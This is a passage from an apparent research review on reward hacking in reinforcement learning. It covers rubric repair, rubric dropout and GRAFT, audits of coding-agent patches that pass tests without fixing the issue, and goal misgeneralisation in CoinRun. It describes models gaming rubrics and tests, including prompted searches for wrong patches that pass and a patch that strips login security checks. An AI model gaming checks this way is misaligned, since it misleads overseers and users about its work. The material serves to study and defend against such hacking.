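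How broadly the designer words the repair also matters. A penalty for any word that adds nothing to the answer would cover "indeed", even if the designer had seen only "actually". Seeing several examples of a flaw should make it easier to find a rule that covers them all.

Ward and colleagues chose tasks and detectors for which penalties fail, and they did not measure how often this happens in practice. The rubric experiments show that failure isn't inevitable. Although the top-two rubrics were incomplete, policies trained on them usually did better than policies trained on the original rubrics.

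### Attacking the rubric before training

One response is to look for more flaws before any policy trains on the reward. *Rubric Armor* does this with a method called RubricArmor, in which language models alternately attack and repair a rubric:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. The verifier checks that the answer really gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
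3. A repairer revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The program accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process continues for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but puts the city in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric catches the false location.

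In every successful attack, an answer earns the highest possible reward but still fails the task. RubricArmor is therefore closer than the top-two method to inspecting the near-optimal set, except that an attacker writes the bad answers, whereas inspection uses behaviour that training has produced.

Yang and colleagues first tested how often the rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score, using nine sets of questions. RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the top-two method and 70.1% for rubrics written directly. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer that contained them, and to 72.8% when it wrote full-scoring answers without trying to make them bad. The average number of criteria barely changed during the repairs, so the improvement did not come from making the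 rubrics longer.

They then trained three models on the rubrics. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general benchmark, after the correction for length.

| Model | Before training | Direct rubrics | Top-two rubrics | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

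RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. Its lead over the top-two method was modest, and only half a point for the strongest of the three models. But it led on every measure that corrected for length or formatting, which suggests that padding does not explain the gain.

The repairs fix only the weaknesses that the attacker finds. Fewer attacks succeeded as the rubrics improved, but a policy that trains for thousands of steps may find a weakness that the attacker missed in seven attempts. The judge can also be wrong about a defect, and the new criterion might then penalise a good answer. Each prompt needs several rounds of calls to a language model, although only once, before training.

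### Changing the training and keeping the criteria

Another response is to keep the reward's criteria and make them harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a new random selection of a rubric's criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that the comparison is fair. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then earns nothing extra whenever that criterion is left out.

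On average, this does not change which answers training favours, but it makes the reward noisier, most of all for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. The researchers suspect that the noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows general improvement, but they have not proven this.

They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to questions from two other benchmarks. The table gives the best score reached at any point during training without dropout, followed by average scores late in training.

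| Model and subject | Best, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the largest model lost 21.5 points from its peak by the end of ordinary training, and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped at each step. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so a designer who could stop training at the peak would need dropout less. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find the peak without a panel of judges. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less likely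 it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In their four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score.

The structure of the rubric affects how well dropout works. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it improved the scores the stronger judge gave in both subjects and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the current answers led to a lower score late in training in medicine than making no change, possibly because the policy was already learning to exploit those criteria.

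Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. The delivery robot's reward has no term for flowers, so randomly ignoring its existing terms would not protect the flowers. The benchmarks in these experiments also use rubrics, so the scores may not reflect a loss of quality that no criterion covers.

Ward and colleagues use a detector without letting it affect the reward, so a model gains no reward by avoiding it. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of parameters to a language model, one meant for wanted behaviour and one for unwanted. When the detector flags an attempt, training changes only the unwanted set; otherwise, it changes both. After training, the researchers delete the unwanted set.

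In the arithmetic task, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts before the deletion and almost never afterwards. In a version where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Deleting one set of parameters did not stop the cheating by itself. When the researchers ignored the detector and trained both sets on every attempt, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion.

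GRAFT also has drawbacks. Models trained with it often did worse at the intended task than models trained with a penalty, perhaps because some useful skills ended up in the deleted parameters. If a model cheats on every attempt, it never practises the real task. Undetected cheating can also survive if it is too different from the kind the detector recognises. In two of the six small tasks, performance fell almost to zero unless the researchers also trained the model part of the time with the unwanted parameters switched off.

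The method doesn't change the faulty reward, so any later training on that reward has to apply the method again. Someone also has to decide what the detector should look for, and comparing successful policies could help with that. Ward and colleagues suggest that a team with several detectors could use some for penalties and others for GRAFT. A designer might then penalise a clearly defined flaw, such as stepping on flowers, and use GRAFT for a flaw they can recognise in only some of its forms.

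## Different programs that pass the same tests

When a policy writes software, every program that passes the tests counts as a success. A computer can do much of the comparing by running two passing programs on further inputs and checking whether their outputs match. Coding is therefore where researchers have come closest to measuring the whole process, from finding differences to repairing the reward and training on the repaired reward.

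Most of the evidence comes from tasks built on real software projects. The agent receives a project's code and an *issue*, a written report of a bug or missing feature. It submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The reward is usually 1 if the patched code passes the tests and 0 otherwise, so all passing patches receive the same reward. Each task also has a reference solution, often the patch the project's developers wrote.

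### Running two patches on the same inputs

*Differential testing* means running two programs on the same inputs to find any where their results differ. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy should reject points with imaginary coordinates, but a user reported that it also rejected ordinary points when automatic evaluation was off. The developers corrected the faulty check. A coding agent's patch instead skipped the check whenever automatic evaluation was off, and it passed the task's tests.

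| Coordinates | Automatic evaluation | Original code | Reference solution | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | On | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Imaginary | On | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Real | Off | Refuses (the bug) | Accepts | Accepts |
| Imaginary | Off | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

The two patches behave differently only on the input in the last row, which the task's tests did not cover. Once somebody finds such an input, the flaw is easy to see, and the input can become a new test.

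Finding the input is harder. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, uses a procedure based on Wang and colleagues' method:

1. Compare the text of the two patches, ignoring spacing and comments. If they match, there is nothing to test.
2. Give a language model the issue, the reference solution and the agent's patch. The model writes a short program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and labels each input according to whether the issue describes that case.
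3. Run this program twice on the reference solution, and drop any input whose result changes between runs.
4. Run it on the agent's patch and look for results that differ from the reference solution's.
5. Decide whether each difference is a mismatch.

The last step is the hardest because it depends on what the task was meant to achieve. Wang and colleagues tested 877 passing patches from three coding agents and found that 29.6% behaved differently from the reference solution. They inspected 77 of these by hand, using the issue, both patches and an input on which the two behaved differently. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such methods, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and still could not classify the other 51. Sometimes the intended result for an input is unclear, and sometimes the reference solution introduced a behaviour that nobody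 asked for.

An easier check is to run all of a project's existing tests, since the benchmark uses only some of them. This exposed 68 incorrect patches among the 877. But 215 of the 260 patches that differential testing flagged also passed this check, so the two methods mostly find different problems.

### Most differences are not mismatches

Rajan's audit, first released in June 2026 and revised in November, applies differential testing to data already used to train a model. The data are 5,016 records of agents at work, released by SWE-smith, a project that makes coding tasks by inserting bugs into working software. Its developers kept each record because the agent's patch passed the tests, then trained a coding model on the collection, so the tests acted as the reward.

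The audit took one patch per task from 12 software projects, leaving out patches whose text matched the reference solution. It reached a result for 873 patches. A language model then reviewed every patch that differed from the reference solution on a case the issue described.

| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same result on every input tried | 343 | 39.3% |
| Different only on cases the issue does not describe | 361 | 41.4% |
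| Different on a described case, judged harmless | 91 | 10.4% |
| Different on a described case, unclear | 18 | 2.1% |
| Different on a described case, judged wrong | 60 | 6.9% |

Of the 530 patches that behaved differently from the reference solution in at least one case, 169 did so on a case the issue described, and the reviewer judged only 60 of those 169 to be wrong. One of the 60 loaded 400 components for recognising programming languages when it should have loaded 589. The harmless differences included the order of results, their formatting and random draws.

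In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did. This can happen because a language model wrote the issues, while the reference solution undoes the inserted bug. If a designer had treated every difference from the reference as an error, the repaired reward would have penalised the better patches.

No person labelled any of the 169 cases. A second model, which did not see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 patches the first had judged wrong and judged another 32 wrong. The share of wrong patches is therefore 6.4% if both models have to agree and 10.5% if one is enough. Both models could also make the same mistakes, which is a concern given how poorly models did on the TRACE dataset. The review also skipped the 361 patches that differed only on other cases, and some of those may have broken behaviour not described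 in the issue.

The number of differences also depends on where the reference solution comes from. In R2E-Gym, another public training set, the reference solutions are real changes made by developers, and there are often many valid ways to add the same feature. In that set, 59% of patches differed only on cases outside the issue, compared with 41% in SWE-smith's data. But the reviewer judged 5.4% of the patches wrong, about the same share as before.

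### Searching for wrong patches on purpose

These figures describe patches from agents that were trying to solve the task. A designer may also want to know which incorrect patches the tests would accept, because later training could find them. Rajan therefore asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The patches were for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks that people have screened for quality.

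Claude Sonnet 4 searched for patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution, and found them for 22.4% of the tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for an average of 57.8% over three runs with the same tests. A low figure from a weak searcher is therefore little evidence that the tests rule out such patches.

Some of these patches may not be wrong. The shares fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only differences on cases that the issue describes. The models had also seen part of the reference solution, which an agent in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 found differing patches for 32.0% of tasks.

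The search also produced false alarms. When Sonnet 5.5 had not seen the reference solution, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched it, apart from spacing and comments. The model was supposed to avoid solving the issue, but for a small bug the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one. The first version of the audit missed this and reported that 28.6% of tasks accepted a wrong patch, although three of the 14 tasks behind that figure had accepted only the correct fix.

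### Checking the repair

A designer who finds a wrong patch can repair the reward by adding a test that the patch fails. Language models can write such tests quickly, but many of the tests are wrong. In Rajan's experiment, 105 model-written tests gave a clear result on the reference solution, which failed 65 of them (61.9%). One test, for example, required a function to do the opposite of what its documentation described. Adding tests like this to the reward would penalise correct work.

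To remove these tests, the program runs each new test on the reference solution before accepting it. If the reference solution fails the test, the program discards the test and asks the model for another. Passing this check does not show that a test catches the wrong patch, so a model also judged whether each test would. Running the tests on both patches could show whether the judge was right in 61 of the cases where it had approved a test.

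| Reference solution | Wrong patch | Approved tests | Effect of adding the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes or fails | 14 | Rejects correct work |
| Passes | Passes | 16 | Leaves the flaw in place |
| Passes | Fails | 31 | Removes this wrong patch |

The judge was right only about half the time. All 14 tests in the first row came from a run without the check on the reference solution. In that run, the judge marked 7 of 8 flawed tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

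The audit now counts a repair only if the reference solution passes the new test and the wrong patch fails it. A second pass through SWE-smith's data brought the number of wrong patches found to 324. Of these, 290 now have a test that meets both conditions, and the model wrote no such test for the other 34. In a newer training set from NVIDIA, the audit judged 9 of 384 patches wrong, and all 9 have such a test.

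However, a test can meet both conditions and still reject a correct patch that works differently from the reference solution. For each task, *Arctic-SWE* (2026) has a model write wrong patches and correct patches that differ from the reference, then scores them with the same program that computes the reward in training. It rejected 30.0% of test suites for accepting wrong patches and 17.6% for rejecting correct ones. A designer who looks only for wrong patches that pass would miss the second fault, and each new test could reject more correct patches.

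### Judging patches by the task description

The reference solution includes choices that the task doesn't require, so the task description may be a better standard. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both. For each passing attempt, one model breaks the description into requirements, looks for any the attempt may violate and writes tests for them. A test is kept only if the reference solution passes it, the attempt fails it, and a second model then confirms that the description requires the behavior it tests. The attempt is refuted if at least one test is kept.

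TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) by leading models on five benchmarks. In one case, a music server had to save the locations of album images in its database. The official test checked only that the server could find the image files. The agent's patch found the files but never created the database column to store their locations, so the feature did not work.

The rate varied from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on a benchmark with only 28 passing attempts. It was 43.5% on DeepSWE, a set of longer coding tasks. Rajan also audited DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones (0.9%).

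The two audits used different models' attempts and different versions of the benchmark, and Rajan left out tasks that already had fixes. But the audits' results may differ more because of what each counted as wrong than because of how often patches differed. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) gave a different answer on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models screening these differences both judged 47 to be wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12. With such a wide gap, we shouldn't treat either rate as the true share of bad patches.

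### What other attempts reveal about a difference

When a task description only implies a requirement, other attempts at the same task can help show whether leaving it out is a fault. Yao and colleagues check how many of the models that passed the task usually leave out the requirement. If more than half do, they blame the description and do not count the omission against the attempt. If the description states the requirement outright, they refute every attempt that violates it, however many there are.

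In one task, for example, a monitoring program had to report a website as recovered after two successful checks in a row. All seven passing attempts reported the recovery with a count of 2, while the reference solution reset the counter first and reported 0. The description did not specify when to reset the counter, so the sensible fix was to add a sentence that did. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks had an unclear description.

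The rule can excuse real failures. Several models may misread a task in the same way, or leave out something they would recognise as necessary because the tests in their training never rewarded it.

Attempts also help to show which tests are missing. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version of TestJack on three of the benchmarks. A model first wrote tests from the description, the existing tests and the reference solution, without seeing any attempts. These tests caught 13.4% of the attempts that the full method had refuted. The program then audited up to three attempts per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others, which raised the share to 72.4% at about 15% of the cost of auditing every attempt.

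This is good evidence for inspecting real successes instead of trying to anticipate every flaw, although the comparison is somewhat biased towards inspection because the full method also started from the attempts. Sharing tests also has a drawback, because the full method had refuted only about half of the attempts that the shared-test version rejected. A mistake about what the task requires does more damage when the program applies it to every attempt.

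### Reviewing groups of attempts during training

Developers can also make such comparisons while a model is training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Beam, a large open-weight model, on more than 100 million attempts at tasks in coding and other fields. For coding tasks, its developers used models to review groups of attempts and look for several kinds of problem:

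- If nearly identical patches received different grades, the grading might be unreliable.
- If every attempt failed, the task might be very hard, but it might also have a broken environment or an unclear description.
- If a passing patch looked suspicious, it might have exploited a gap in the tests.
- If the hidden tests relied on assumptions that the description did not support, they might be rejecting correct work.

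The first of these checks is the reverse of differential testing, because it looks for different rewards for the same behaviour. It needs no reference solution, and it can reveal a fault that a single attempt would not show.

During training, Reflection AI used a separate model to check each passing patch for reward hacking. A flagged patch received the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length. Reflection AI updated the checking model's instructions as new kinds of hacking appeared, and removed tasks when it found faults in them. Removing a task is simpler than repairing its tests and avoids the risk of a bad repair, but the model being trained then gets no practice on it. Reflection AI could remove tasks because it had started with several million and needed only about one million.

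Beam shows that group review is practical at a very large scale, but not how much the review improved the model, because the same training run included many other safeguards.

### Do better tests train better programmers?

In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on successive versions of the same tests. They used eight models to collect 64 programs for each of about 20,000 programming problems. In each round, they gave a language model a few of these programs and their test results, and it wrote new tests. Some of the new tests had to separate programs that earlier tests had not, with at least one program passing and at least one failing.

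Over three rounds, the average number of tests per problem rose from about 11 to 35. The researchers then trained the same small model on the tests from each round. Its average score on coding benchmarks was 46.6 with the initial tests, and 47.2, 48.5 and 49.0 with the tests from rounds one, two and three.

The trend supports repairing tests by comparing programs, but the steps are small, and differences between training runs could explain some of them. Later rounds also included more problems. The gain may also have come from harder tests separating attempts that would otherwise earn equal reward, which gives training more to learn from even if few attempts were exploiting a flaw. Ruan and colleagues removed tests that fewer than 10% of the programs passed, because such tests were probably wrong, but they cannot guarantee that the remaining tests are correct.

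Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found almost no benefit from better tests. Zhang used 250 short programming tasks and chose the main analyses in advance. One group of models trained on the original tests, about three per task, and the other trained on roughly a hundred newer tests per task. After 400 training steps with each of five seeds, the models trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on new tasks. The true gap is unlikely to be more than about 0.75 points, according to the analysis.

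Nearly half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones were actually wrong, so the original tests did reward bad code. But the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and their share did not grow during training. This shows that a reward can contain many mismatches without training making them worse, though the models were small and the tasks short, so the result may not apply to agents that work on a whole software project.

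### Which errors to repair first

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation for why some errors spread and others don't. They trained a very small language model on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted both the correct answer and a planted wrong one. In some runs each problem had its own wrong answer, and in others many problems shared the same one.

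Sharing matters because one model answers all the problems, so training on one changes its answers to the rest. Many training methods compare each reward with the average. If the verifier currently accepts a share V of the model's answers, an accepted answer gets a push of 1 − V and a rejected one gets a push of −V. Suppose a share u of the problems accept a particular wrong answer. If the model gives this answer equally often on every problem, and training on each problem affects the others equally, the average push is

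u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

When half of all answers pass, a wrong answer that passes on 80% of the problems gets a push of +0.3 and becomes more common. One that passes on 10% gets a push of −0.4 and becomes rarer. Once the model improves and the pass rate V reaches 90%, even the first answer gets a push of −0.1. In practice, the problems on which the model is most likely to give the wrong answer count for more.

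The experiments broadly matched this account. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when every problem had its own wrong answer, and 16% when all 64 problems shared one. The rise to 16% is within the margin of error, but at a higher learning rate the percentage rose by 60 points. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, it no longer mattered how many problems shared the wrong answer.

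They then compared two repairs. The model had learned one wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and a different wrong answer for each problem. One repair removed the shared answer from all the problems, and the other removed all the problem-specific answers. Both removed the same number of errors from the verifier, so an audit that counts errors would rate them equally.

| Learning rate | True accuracy after removing the shared error | Advantage over removing the specific errors |
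|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.7% | 8 points |
| 0.003 | Not compared here | 38 points |

At the lower learning rate, removing the specific errors instead brought the model to 90.9% accuracy. Most of that 8-point gap would probably have appeared without sharing parameters across problems, since a lookup-table policy with separate parameters for each problem showed a gap of 6 points. At the higher learning rate, sharing seems to account for about 32 points of the 38-point gap. The verifier accepted at least 97% of answers after either repair, so a designer watching only the reward would not have noticed the difference.

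The model was tiny and its errors were planted, and a shared error meant exactly the same two digits. In real code, a shared error would more likely be a habit, such as leaving out the database change a new feature needs. Li and colleagues suggest that the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment did not spread because each was specific to one task, but they have not tested this.

If the explanation holds for larger models, a designer should group wrong patches by the mistake they share and first repair the mistakes that many tasks reward and the model already tends to make. A check that Zhang used before training could help find these mistakes. It samples 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail stronger ones. The tasks with high counts were largely those where training later rewarded wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80).

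The harm an error could do matters as well as how far it might spread. One of the wrong patches in Rajan's audit removed security checks from a login service, including the requirement for an encrypted connection. A designer should probably repair that test early, even if no other task rewards the same mistake.

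## What comparing policies cannot reveal

If every passing program contains the same mistake, running them against one another won't reveal it. Comparing policies can also fail because a policy that behaves well now may behave badly in a new environment or after further training.

### Flaws that every successful policy shares

The delivery robot that drops its parcel on every route has a flaw of this kind. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training process alone may reveal nothing about such flaws. They consider a language model that earns 1 when a verifier accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. The verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. The average reward is therefore

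P(accepted) = P(correct) + P(hack)

and training raises the total, whichever part grows.

Training in which every accepted answer is correct can leave the same record as training in which some accepted answers are hacks, because the verifier can give the same verdicts in both cases. This is true even if the record includes every answer, parameter and gradient. An alarm based on the record would therefore go off equally often in both cases. Even if hacks are known to exist, the record does not show which answers they are. No adjustment based on it can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers, because an adjustment that helps in one case may do harm in another where the hacks and the correct answers are swapped.

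Training twenty models instead of one may show that the models give different accepted answers, but it does not show which of those answers are wrong.

Inspection can still help despite the proof, because the proof allows correctness to be anything compatible with the verifier's verdicts, while a person who reads the answers usually knows something about the task. For example, someone who sees a model weaken a test can object without a label. But that knowledge comes from outside the training record, and comparing policies only helps the person apply it.

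Moya and colleagues get their outside knowledge from *audits*, which determine whether an accepted answer is correct. During training, they add a correction that pushes the model away from the hacks the audits find. On its own, this push can also make correct answers rarer, because the same parameters produce both. They therefore remove the part of the push that would change the overall acceptance rate, so the remaining push makes correct answers more likely by the same amount that it makes hacks less likely.

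One test of this used a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended in the right two digits but was wrong before that, so the model could pass by copying it. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

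The result is impressive, but the task had one planted hack that worked in every prompt, so a few audited examples probably taught the model to stop copying altogether. A flaw that takes many forms would need more audits. The theory also assumes that the audits cover every hack the model produces. Even a quarter of the accepted answers is a lot to check in a large training run.

Auditing before training could at least show how urgently a flaw needs fixing. In a simpler simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of hacks among accepted answers. At 50%, correctness fell throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 10% it kept rising for as long as they recorded it. For the delivery robot, an audit might mean opening a few delivered parcels.

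### Policies that behave alike until something changes

A policy can also look faultless because no situation has yet exposed its mistake. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its reward expresses. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts on the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

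On the training levels, getting the coin and going right require the same actions, so comparing policies on them cannot show which one the agent has learned. Training with new seeds did not reveal this either, because the behaviour was consistent across seeds.

In another of their tests, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more complicated explanation than a general preference for colour over shape. They simplified the maze so that they could train over a thousand agents, and began with 100 that differed only in their seeds.

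Most of the 100 agents chose the yellow gem over a red line. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem. Most could still find their way as well as before. An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn during training to find the yellow line using either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that agents relying on the red grid went for the gem, because a green line is hard to see in that grid, and that those relying on the green grid went for the line.

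The best way to address this limit is to compare policies in new situations as well as familiar ones. This can work well, but the results depend on which situations the designer chooses. A designer who tested these agents only with a red line would have concluded that nearly all of them had learned the same thing.

Some differences are also too rare to find with a few seeds. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. The mazes were very simple and used pure colours, so the study does not show how often such differences occur in larger systems.

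### Generating rival objectives on purpose

If every seed leads to an agent that runs right, a designer has to produce the alternative some other way. Stuart Armstrong (2021), in *$100/$50 rewards for good references*, offered money for references to a method that could do this. He wanted a neural network that would infer both possible rewards from CoinRun data, one for the coin and one for reaching the right, without knowing the game in advance. It could instead produce two policies, which he would test by putting the coin in the middle of the level. One reply warned that simply training several reward models might not work, because the two rewards make identical predictions on the training levels.

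The methods that followed get round this by using new, unlabelled data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a version for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. It trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled examples but give different answers on new ones. A person then labels some of the new examples to find the best classifier. The number of labels that is enough is

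m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

where N is the number of classifiers, δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong one, and Δ is the gap in error rate between the best and the second best. With two classifiers and a 5% chance of a wrong choice, about 35 labels are enough if the gap is 50 percentage points, but nearly 900 are needed for the same guarantee if it is 10 points. A person can therefore choose between very different candidates much more cheaply than between similar ones.

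In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the original game. Their agent first trained on the usual levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any reward, and used what it saw to form two candidate rewards. One corresponded to the coin and the other to the right-hand side. For each candidate, a person looked at a picture of a moment that scored highly, then chose the candidate for the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels with that candidate as its reward. The table shows how often each agent got the coin on 50,000 test levels.

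| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Candidate reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent did little better than a rule that ignores the coin, so it probably collected most coins by accident. The proposal therefore worked, at least in this game, and a single choice by a person seems to have added about six points. But with the chosen reward, the agent still missed the coin on 28% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and it needs examples of new levels where the two goals lead to different behavior. A designer who never thought of moving the coin would not have those examples.

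*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version for images and text. It trains classifiers to disagree confidently on the new inputs where they already disagree most. In one test, on photographs where the kind of bird mostly matched the background, one classifier learned to identify the bird with 92.8% accuracy and another learned to identify the background with 90.7% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 84.7% for the bird and 63.1% for the background.

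The designer has to set roughly how often the classifiers should disagree. A setting of 10% worked best when the true rate was 10%, while a setting of 50% did poorly when the true rate was lower. Daniels and colleagues also warn that classifiers may disagree about something irrelevant, just as two delivery robots may differ only in which side of the pavement they use.

### When the remedy is a new situation

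In CoinRun, the written reward was correct from the start because it rewarded only reaching the coin. If a designer saw the agent run past the coin and doubled the coin's value, nothing would change, because every successful run on the training levels would still end at the coin and earn the larger reward.

Moving the coin during training helped. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent generalised much better when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. Other tasks can require more variation. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, it continued to rely on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

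A designer can tell the two problems apart by checking the return in the new situation. As Langosco and colleagues explain, behaviour that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on it, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly. The delivery robot that tramples the flowers still earns a high return, so its reward needs repair. Suppose instead that the robot has trained only at houses where the door is at the end of the pavement. At a house with a side door, it walks to the end of the pavement, stops and never earns the 10 points, so it needs to train at more kinds of house.

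*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes using a program to find the environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, then training the agent on them. As long as the agent ignores the true goal, these will include environments that expose the mistake, and with idealised training the method is guaranteed to prevent goal misgeneralisation. But the program needs a reward that is correct in the new environments, or it will measure the shortfall wrongly. A designer who suspects both a faulty reward and goal misgeneralisation should therefore check the reward first.

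### Policies that behave identically but work differently

A closer look might show that CoinRun agents differ slightly in training. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* rules out such hidden differences in a small simulation where a taxi has to complete five jobs before it runs out of fuel. The researchers trained 100 neural networks to imitate an optimal driver, changing only the seed. They then used a model checker, which calculates every state a policy can reach and how likely it is, rather than relying on sample journeys. It showed that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed all five jobs.

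But the networks relied on their inputs differently. The researchers measured how much a small change in each input affected a network's output. Some networks were more sensitive to fuel than to the taxi's horizontal position, and others were the reverse. To see whether such differences mattered, they gave five of these networks more jobs to complete. The table gives the probability of completing them all.

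| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

None of the five could complete nine. Even a perfect comparison on the original task would have given no reason to prefer the second network to the first.

The designer can again change the task and repeat the comparison. Keeping several networks may also help. A majority vote among the five networks always completed seven jobs but failed at eight. When any action recommended by at least one network was allowed, some sequence of choices still completed all ten jobs with certainty, but finding it would require knowing which recommendation to follow.

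These networks learned by imitation, so the study does not show how often training on a reward produces such hidden differences. It also does not show that the ranking of inputs predicts which network will fail.

Looking inside an agent can also be misleading. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images and found that its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. This showed that the agent had learned the wrong goal, but not what that goal was. The estimates were highest next to the end wall, which suggests that the agent would stop there, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

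### Repairs that hold only for the policies checked

Suppose the designer has found every flaw in the policies they inspected, and the repaired reward now ranks those policies correctly. It may still rank others wrongly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

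Two reward functions are *hackable* if there is a pair of policies where switching from one to the other increases the return under one reward and reduces it under the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. Equal returns don't count as a disagreement, so a reward that gives every policy the same return is unhackable with respect to any other reward, even though it is useless for choosing between policies.

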